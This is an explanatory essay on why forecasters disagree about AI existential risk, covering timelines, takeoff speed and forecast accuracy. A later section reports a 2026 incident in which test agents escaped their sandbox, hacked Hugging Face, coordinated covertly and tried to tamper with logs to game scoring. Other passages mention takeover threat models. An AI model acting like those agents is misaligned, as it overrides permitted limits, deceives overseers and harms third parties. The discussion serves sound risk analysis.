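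The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptics. The question was what would happen if alignment researchers became less worried, and a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to care whether it should be 0.05%. A better test would be how sceptics would respond if researchers they distrusted became much more worried, or if researchers who had always dismissed the risk changed sides.

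Some participants openly deferred to their peers during the study. One sceptic doubled a forecast because most people had given higher ones, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Another raised an estimate of the risk from instrumental convergence partly because they learned that a particular person was more worried than expected. To separate deference from shared information, researchers could show people everything their peers had seen and then test whether the peers' opinions still changed their forecasts. Anyone whose forecast still changed would be relying on their peers' judgement, which can be reasonable if those peers have been right before.

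### How far the results can be trusted

The study had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. The study can therefore show that well-informed people may argue for weeks and remain far apart, but not how common this is. The selection may also have favoured people who are hard to persuade. All 11 sceptics had already taken part in a tournament that encouraged experts to change their minds, and anyone it had convinced would not have qualified as a sceptic. No comparison group followed the news for eight weeks without arguing, so the researchers could not measure how much of the small change came from argument.

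The rankings of the cruxes are also uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their participants, only a few questions consistently stayed near the top, and for the sceptics most of the order was noise. People's answers also depended on how long they thought. One question asked about two AI disasters in succession, the second much worse than the first. After about ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their original estimate.

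Participants sometimes failed to predict what would change their minds. Concerned forecasters often said that new AI policies would make little difference, but three of them became less worried during the study because of policy or public attention. A question that looks like a weak crux in a survey may matter more once the event happens, and a strong one may matter less.

Critics found the outcome being forecast too narrow. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary largely shared the concerned group's views but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and called the focus on extinction possibly misleading. The study's definition also included a permanent collapse, but not a future in which AI takes control permanently and leaves a large human population alive. Carlsmith would count the permanent loss of control as a catastrophe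 in most cases. Someone who feared this future could have given a low forecast and looked like a sceptic.

The groups look closer in some ways under a broader definition of catastrophe. The study also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. The concerned group's median was 32 times the sceptics', compared with 250 times for existential catastrophe at the start of the study, though the gap in percentage points was slightly larger. The groups were closer still on a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

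## How much of the gap timelines explain

The two groups' forecasts were closer for the next thousand years than for this century, which suggests that they disagree partly about timing. But many arguments about AI risk treat timing as the whole dispute. A sceptic says that human-level AI is a century away, a concerned person answers with a graph of recent progress, and both assume that settling the timeline would also settle how dangerous AI is.

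Timelines are expectations about when AI will reach a stated milestone. How much of the gap they explain depends heavily on which milestone people mean.

### Two ways an early date can raise the risk

A person's probability of catastrophe by 2100 combines a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone with a view of how dangerous that would be:

risk by 2100 = sum, over each year t up to 2100, of P(AI first reaches the milestone in t) × P(catastrophe by 2100 if it does)

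Suppose two people agree about how dangerous AGI is but disagree about when it will arrive. For simplicity, AGI can arrive only in 2035, 2060, 2085 or after 2100, and only AGI can cause the catastrophe.

| AGI arrives | Catastrophe by 2100 if so | Early forecaster's probability | Late forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| 2060 | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| 2085 | 2% | 5% | 40% |
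| After 2100 | 0% | 5% | 20% |

The early forecaster's risk is 0.60 × 10% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.05 × 2%, which is 7.6%. The late forecaster's is 3.3%. They disagree strongly about dates, but their risk estimates differ only by a factor of 2.3.

Building AGI earlier can raise the risk by 2100 because it leaves more years in which AGI could cause a catastrophe. If AGI brings a risk of 0.1% a year for as long as it exists, AGI built in 2035 adds 6.3% by 2100, and AGI built in 2085 adds 1.5%. An early date also leaves less time to prepare. From 2026, there are nine years until 2035 and 59 until 2085 for researchers to work on alignment and governments to agree on rules.

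Extending the forecast's deadline helps separate the effect of longer exposure from the effect of poor preparation. Fifty extra years of exposure matter a lot in a forecast to 2100 but very little in one for the next thousand years. Poor preparation still matters under the longer deadline, because nobody can prepare better after a permanent catastrophe.

### Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100

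Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups about "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They would count it as achieved once more than 60% of a panel of American economists agreed that it existed. The median sceptic gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives a rough probability of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives:

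sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 = 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 = 23%

If the groups swapped their forecasts for powerful AI but kept these conditional risks, the sceptics' estimate would stay at about 0.12% and the concerned group's would rise to 20.5%, widening the gap slightly.

Dividing medians is only an illustration. The person with the median forecast for catastrophe need not be the one with the median forecast for powerful AI, and the division assumes that weaker AI could not cause the catastrophe. The figures also do not show when in the century each group expected powerful AI, so the groups could still differ in how many years of risk they expected, but that difference would have to be very large to explain the gap. Suppose the concerned group expected powerful AI in 2040 and everyone agreed on a constant yearly risk afterwards. The concerned group's 23% would imply a risk of about 0.43%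 a year. To get 0.13% from the same yearly risk, the sceptics would have to expect powerful AI about four months before the deadline.

The sceptics were more doubtful that people would widely deploy powerful AI. Their median probability that someone would develop it by 2100 without wide deployment was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. They thought people might decide against deploying it or find it too expensive. Subtracting these figures from each group's probability of development leaves about a 70% chance of wide deployment for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned group. The risks given wide deployment are then 0.17% and 24%, so this doubt explains little of the gap either.

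### The disputed years come later

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This would mean AI had at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which the researchers take to mean that they thought displacement was less than 50% likely.

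Timelines could explain a large part of the gap if the milestone is displacement. The median dates do not give each group's probability of displacement by 2100, but suppose it was 5% for the sceptics and 85% for the concerned group. If catastrophe requires displacement, the risk of catastrophe given displacement is 0.12% ÷ 0.05, or 2.4%, for the sceptics and 20% ÷ 0.85, or 23.5%, for the concerned group. These conditional risks differ by a factor of about 10, compared with about 170 when the milestone was powerful AI.

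But a sceptic who expects people to keep control of very capable AI will put displacement far in the future for that reason, so the dates already reflect much of the disagreement about control. The question was also hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement included people who defer to AI advisers that serve their interests, or people who gradually turn into artificial intelligences themselves. Some participants did not consider displacement necessarily bad.

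The forecasts for the next thousand years are easier to interpret. The table gives the median probability that AI will cause at least one severe outcome in that time: human extinction (through misuse or otherwise), a halving of the human population, or a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
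| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The figures for each period do not add up exactly because each is a separate median. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of 4.6 for the period before 2100, but by a factor of only 1.3 for the whole period. Much of their disagreement about severe harm in general is therefore about when it will happen. The concerned group expects the danger to come soon and then largely pass. The sceptics' figures imply that the yearly risk is slightly higher in the 22nd century than in this one, and about a fifth as high after 2200.

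This agreement may not extend to extinction. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For extinction through human misuse of AI over the same period, the concerned group's median was 0.5%, only 17 times the sceptics' 0.03%. The thousand-year figures combine extinction with lesser harms, so they do not show whether the sceptics expect extinction in later centuries or mostly disasters that people survive. Some sceptics did expect a major collapse of civilisation followed by recovery.

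In written comments and three follow-up calls, the sceptics explained why so much time might pass between powerful AI and displacement. They thought that even an AI that can do 95% of cognitive work may leave many important tasks to people, just as self-driving cars handled ordinary roads long before they could cope with every situation. They also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills such as walking and handling objects are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. An AI would need physical skills to gain control of resources, and several sceptics doubted that robots would be good enough by 2100. Two of them said they would change their views on AI progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do, because they expected limited gains from training on more text.

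The sceptic called James said he would see the risk very differently in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected AGI to take longer than experts think, then more time to pass before a superintelligence became misaligned, and a long time after that before it could kill everyone. The concerned group thought these delays might be short or not happen at all. They argued that once AI matches people, it can do AI research faster and more cheaply than people can. They also argued that it might not need robots, since it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

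Two forecasts for 2030 suggest that some of these delays matter more than others. One question, borrowed from the forecasting site Metaculus, was whether a robotic AI system could assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. Flint, a sceptic, gave this a 75% chance, while Yael, who was concerned, gave it 33%. Yet Flint's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 1.1% whether it happened or not. The other question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software better than itself at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. Pascal, who was concerned, gave this 75%, and Ash, a sceptic, gave it 10%. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer should close about 22% of their disagreement about catastrophe. Almost all the change in percentage points would be in Pascal's estimate, however, because even a positive answer would raise Ash's only from 0.1% to 0.12%.

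### How quickly could AI outgrow people?

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already arguing at length in 2008 about the idea that AI might soon improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their blog posts on whether generally intelligent AI would increase its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". In the scenario that Haggstrom (2013) describes, people build an AI that is better than they are at building AI. That AI builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, and within perhaps weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world.

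*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries and no single moment marking the change. Yudkowsky thought the whole process could take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. If Yudkowsky is right, the sceptics' interval between powerful AI and displacement almost disappears.

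Christiano later took over the gradualist side and proposed a test. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he gave fast takeoff about a one-third chance. Output now grows about 3% a year, doubling roughly every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than any economic change in history.

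Christiano expects AI's effects to grow gradually, mainly because a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first and is already useful. Before there is AI that is excellent at improving itself, there should be AI that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre version will already have sped up research. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that early versions often have almost no effect. The Wright brothers, for example, built prototypes, but not ones that "flew but 80% slower". He also thought that regulation would keep useful AI out of the economy. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but the vaccine would still have to wait for approval. He mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

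Yudkowsky also pointed out that human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, so a small change could greatly increase that ability once it happened to help. AI companies do try to make their products useful, so he expected them to find such improvements earlier and one at a time. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire a sales department. Hiring one would make its sales jump, but a company that cared about profit would have done so earlier.

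Alexander found this reply persuasive and gave the chimpanzee comparison less weight. He also noticed that both men kept choosing the comparisons that suited them, such as the atomic bomb for sudden change and the Industrial Revolution for gradual change. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study similarly disagreed about which past events the arrival of advanced AI resembles.

The 2023 participants made a forecast close to Christiano's test, estimating the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 43%. The sceptics' answers ranged from 0.1% to 11.2%, with a median of 2%, so the two ranges did not overlap. The groups disagreed much more sharply about this than about when powerful AI would arrive. But six of the 11 concerned participants thought that such growth would lower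 the risk of catastrophe, so agreeing on when it would happen would not make the groups agree about the danger. And if Yudkowsky is right, there may never be a year of explosive growth to observe.

Takeoff speed also has mixed effects on risk. As Alexander explains, a slow takeoff gives people time to test weaker systems and persuade governments to act, but it leaves many competing companies and states in control of AI. In a fast takeoff, researchers need a solution to alignment before they can test it on a system powerful enough to matter, though a careful developer who built such a system first could act without waiting for anyone else. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff and is still very worried about AI risk.

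"Short timelines" can be ambiguous for the same reason. Christiano argued that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because its effects begin before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky objected that this treats the date of superintelligence as fixed, when people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too. Someone can expect the first great economic effects of AI early and superintelligence late, so whether their timelines are short depends on which date is meant.

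### Slow spread and fast research

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology", and Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. People often misleadingly describe the disagreement as one between long and short timelines.

On their site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities keep improving rapidly. They divide the path from technical advance to social change into four stages. Developers create a more capable model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model shortens only the first. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of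 the delay are well known.

They were therefore puzzled when many readers became interested in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They had not predicted that progress would stop, so neither a weak model nor an impressive one would be evidence for or against their view. Graphs of rising test scores have so little effect on sceptics who think as they do because the graphs are evidence about the first stage, while these sceptics' doubts are about the other three.

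*AI 2027* argues that AI research is different because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because redesigning itself would not let AI remove the external limits on building and deploying powerful systems. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself. The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that safety concerns would delay the use of advanced AI for a very long time.

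Slow adoption would not by itself make AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this does not seem especially hard. An economist who agrees that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly could still worry about what a misaligned system might do inside the company that built it.

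In November 2025, the two sides set out what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it were developed and deployed within the next decade. They expected AI to match human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought that in 2029 it might still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight to Paris. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

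They agreed about much of the danger too. All considered alignment unsolved and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. None wanted current AI to control critical systems, and all thought that a rapid increase in AI's abilities inside a secretive company could be catastrophic. But they disagreed about strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicted that other forms of control would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected those controls to keep helping.

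The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop, where some of its authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Their predictions for the next few years overlapped, although their views of the long run differed greatly. Similarly, in the 2023 study, questions about events before 2030 accounted for little of the disagreement about 2100.

### What people expect now

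Some forecasters have moved their dates since then, but in the latest surveys timelines do not distinguish superforecasters from AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI on sale to the public that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as paying a person.

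The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for the chance that it does not happen this century lowers these figures to about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the experts' forecasts reach even odds some years after 2050.

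The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. The two groups also made nearly identical forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the AI experts' median for human extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. The two surveys questioned different panels, and superforecasters may have become more worried about extinction since 2022. But if superforecasters still give much lower risk estimates than experts, it cannot be because they expect AGI later.

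Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expect strong AGI much sooner. Their medians in the joint statement were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario seven months earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its timelines have become slightly shorter again. One milestone it tracks is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach that point well before AI could replace a lawyer or run a factory.

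80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by five kinds of expert and finds that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. According to the review, none of the forecasts is especially reliable, and they neither establish nor rule out AGI in the near future. A sceptic therefore has no strong reason to adopt the earliest dates, but anyone who is unworried about AI risk only because they expect AGI to be a century away now disagrees with most of the people who forecast it.

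### Early dates with low risk, and the reverse

A direct test of how far timelines explain the disagreement would compare when people expect AGI with their risk estimates. In a survey of AI experts, Field asked when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it. Someone who wants AGI in 2100 might expect it in 2030 and be worried for that reason.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report allow a small test of how much timelines matter, because his feasibility premise is a forecast for 2070. Twelve people, including Carlsmith, gave figures for feasibility, alignment difficulty and overall risk. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put people in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The rank correlation with overall risk is 0.46 for feasibility and 0.79 for alignment difficulty. Adding the anonymous computer scientist, who gave no figure for alignment difficulty, lowers the feasibility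 correlation to 0.17. The sample is very small, and some positive correlation is inevitable because overall risk depends on both premises, but in this group views on alignment predict concern better than timelines do.

The computer scientist was almost certain that people could build such systems by 2070, and still gave one of the lowest overall estimates.

The philosopher David Wallace, by contrast, doubts that the technology will arrive by then, but his other answers imply a risk of about 17% if it does, compared with about 8% for Carlsmith.

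## Whether new evidence changes sceptics' minds

Rapid progress in AI should therefore worry Wallace more, but make little difference to the computer scientist. Many sceptics say more generally that a demonstration would persuade them where a theory does not. Events since 2022 have tested this claim. AI systems have passed tests that most forecasters thought they were years from passing, and in July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into a company's systems without permission.

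### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
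|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on this subject should now trust the experts more. On the Olympiad alone, the experts assigned the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65, but this overstates the experts' advantage because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all four results.

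The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate than the experts on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

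Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters could do well on such questions by expecting the future to resemble the past, so a good score is weak evidence that they would foresee a departure from past patterns.

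### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of that year's six problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), this was just enough for a gold medal.

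Whether an AI has won gold depends on the conditions set. The institute counted the result. In the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI says its model followed the human contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs would not satisfy the *IMO Grand Challenge*, which requires formal proofs that a computer can check. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires the AI to be open-source, and the question remained unresolved after the two announcements.

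However, a superforecaster could not easily defend the 2035 forecast by pointing to the stricter terms. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems in the same year. Its system had help with the wording of the questions and needed days rather than hours, but one would expect both shortcomings to disappear well before 2035.

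Epoch AI argues that the medals showed little new about AI. The five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. This is a good reason not to have been very surprised in July 2025, but it does not make the 2022 forecasts any more accurate, because it means AI had reached this level even earlier.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano calculated in advance how the result should affect someone who trusted them equally. If an AI won gold in time, that person should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight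 as Christiano, because 16% is twice 8%. If none did, they should give Christiano only 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, because 92% is about 1.1 times 84%.

Few people in this dispute have said so clearly in advance what a result would mean. But Christiano added that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much either way, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the question. He expected worldviews to be "modestly undermined" more often than falsified. After OpenAI's announcement, a commenter on his post thought Yudkowsky had more or less won, though perhaps not by the bet's exact terms. Another reader commented that they could no longer remember which underlying views the bet was supposed to test. Both men are very worried about AI, so the result could only support one worried person's view of progress against another's.

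### Does accuracy go with concern?

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between people's accuracy in short-run forecasts and their estimates of long-run existential risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. A clear correlation would have given either sceptics or the concerned a reason to reconsider, depending on which group's estimates were closer to those of the better forecasters.

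This is a weak test of the AI dispute, because the accuracy score covered all 38 questions, including those about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, and someone can be accurate on those topics without being accurate on AI. The two sides' forecasts for the next three years may also be too similar for the outcomes to show which side is right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

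Superforecasters can also accept that they predicted AI test results badly and still reasonably keep a low estimate of the danger. Whether AI could overpower humanity depends partly on how governments, armies and companies would respond, and superforecasters may understand those institutions better than machine-learning researchers do. The median sceptic in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI by 2100, so becoming certain of it would hardly change their estimate of the risk.

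### Are forecasters still too cautious?

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of AI experts made the same kind of mistake. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

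A reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which added just two to the problems that AI could solve. The experts' forecast was still far too low, but the jump from one problem to five makes the improvement in AI look larger than it was.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

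Forecasters did better in other comparisons. Prieto (2023) examined 69 forecasts about AI from the site Metaculus and found no evidence that they were biased in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that predictions of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly about right, except in cybersecurity. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in 2025 underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. People who volunteer for surveys like these probably follow AI closely, which may be why they did better than the superforecasters of 2022.

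Superforecasters also no longer expect slower progress than experts on every measure. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In the 2026 survey of timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. This shows that a person can share the superforecasters' general approach and expect fast progress. It does not show that anyone learned from the mistake about the Olympiad, because these may not be the same superforecasters who were so far off.

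### Where the cruxes stand

The best shared crux from the 2023 study was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can survive and spread on their own. That question is still open. METR investigated the July 2026 incident, in which agents got out of a test environment and into other people's systems. The incident is relevant to the crux, but METR was examining what the agents did and why. It did not conclude that they could keep themselves running against people trying to switch them off.

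Another crux was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. The nearest recent figures come from a different group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts give an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. These figures are for catastrophe rather than extinction and stop at 2050, so they cannot be compared with the 3% chance of extinction by 2100 that experts gave in 2022.

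More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he does, the superforecasters will again have greatly underestimated progress, but a sceptic will again be able to say that this doesn't show they underestimated the danger.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 are closer to the demonstration that sceptics have asked for, because they concern how AI systems behave. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have been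 working separately had been using an unauthorised shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents seem mainly to have been trying to understand how the test was scored. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

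Many people who worry about AI risk will see this as the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. OpenAI gave the agents a task, and they acquired access, information and allies because these helped with it. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face or given them a desire for power. This reading assumes that agents with quite different tasks would also use forbidden means if these were useful, and would do so more successfully as they became more capable. If the agents behaved this way only because their task was to hack, the incident shows much less about an agent that manages a warehouse.

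LeCun, who blamed leaky sandboxes, treats the events as a failure of testing and security. Plenty of evidence supports him. OpenAI asked its models to break into things, had reduced their safeguards for the purpose, and put them in an environment they could escape. This is reassuring only if the unusual conditions produced the behaviour and engineers will get better at containing agents faster than agents get better at escaping. Repairing one sandbox does not show that the second assumption is true.

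OpenAI's statement supports both readings. OpenAI described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and also said that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". These descriptions are compatible, since something about the agents' training led them to try to get out and poor isolation let them succeed.

The details do not clearly favour either side. The agents were trying to get a good score, which fits the argument by Ngo and colleagues that training rewards whatever looks good to the people doing the scoring. Their behaviour is weaker evidence that AI systems form lasting aims of their own, because the agents had no evident purpose beyond the test. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out that one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.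 A sceptic can take this as a sign that training can produce restraint, though someone concerned about AI risk can answer that the refusal did not stop the other agents.

The outcome is just as ambiguous. The attack lasted only a few days and caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so it fits the superforecasters' apparent view that people will build dangerous systems and then cope. But Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not learn that they had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

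Further investigation could distinguish between the two readings better than argument can. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that investigators should be able to rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also train models without particular parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

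If the behaviour disappeared once researchers removed a few episodes that had rewarded cheating, the incident would look like the result of a learned habit with a known source. If models with ordinary safeguards still took forbidden shortcuts in office work, it would be hard to blame the hacking test. Nobody outside OpenAI can run most of these experiments without its cooperation. Another commenter on the report criticised OpenAI for restricting the investigators' access and wanted them to be as independent as transport accident investigators in the United States.

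Reactions to the incident mostly followed people's earlier views. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who has long written about AI risk, called it "absolutely wild" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. She thought it was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. LeCun was still calling an AI takeover science fiction in October. The typical participant in the 2023 study had expected examples of instrumental convergence to make no difference.

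### People who changed their minds

Researchers seldom ask the same people the same questions more than once, which makes it harder to tell how new evidence affects people's views. AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in 2022 with the same wording, but only 45 of the 740 respondents had answered the earlier one, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. A change in the average answer between surveys like these may only reflect a change in who replied.

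The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel should eventually provide better evidence on whether sceptics change their minds. *Introducing LEAP* describes a plan to question the same panel for three years. In spring 2026 the institute repeated one of its original questions for the first time, but that question was about AI's overall effect on society, not the probability of extinction.

Individual accounts are more informative about people's reasons, and most of them concern what AI can do. François Chollet, who created a well-known test of general reasoning called ARC-AGI, has a reputation for deflating optimistic claims about AI. In 2025 he said he now expected AGI sooner, because researchers had made progress on what he saw as the main obstacles, such as models' weakness at recalling and applying what they had learned. By contrast, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who follows the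 field just as closely and was looking at the same progress, had become more doubtful that models would soon learn on the job as people do, picking up small improvements from their failures. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) reports both changes.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster explains why he changed his mind about language models. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, partly because of their results in forecasting tournaments. He also came to think that hard-to-define judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed, and that a machine can make up for poor judgement by doing a week's research in half an hour. The evidence therefore changed both his opinion of the machines and one of the assumptions behind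 his doubts.

None of these people said they had changed their estimate of existential risk. Hinton is the best-known person whose view of the danger did change. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away and no longer thought so. This new forecast was enough to make the danger urgent for him. The same progress did not alarm LeCun, who expects people to keep control of AI.

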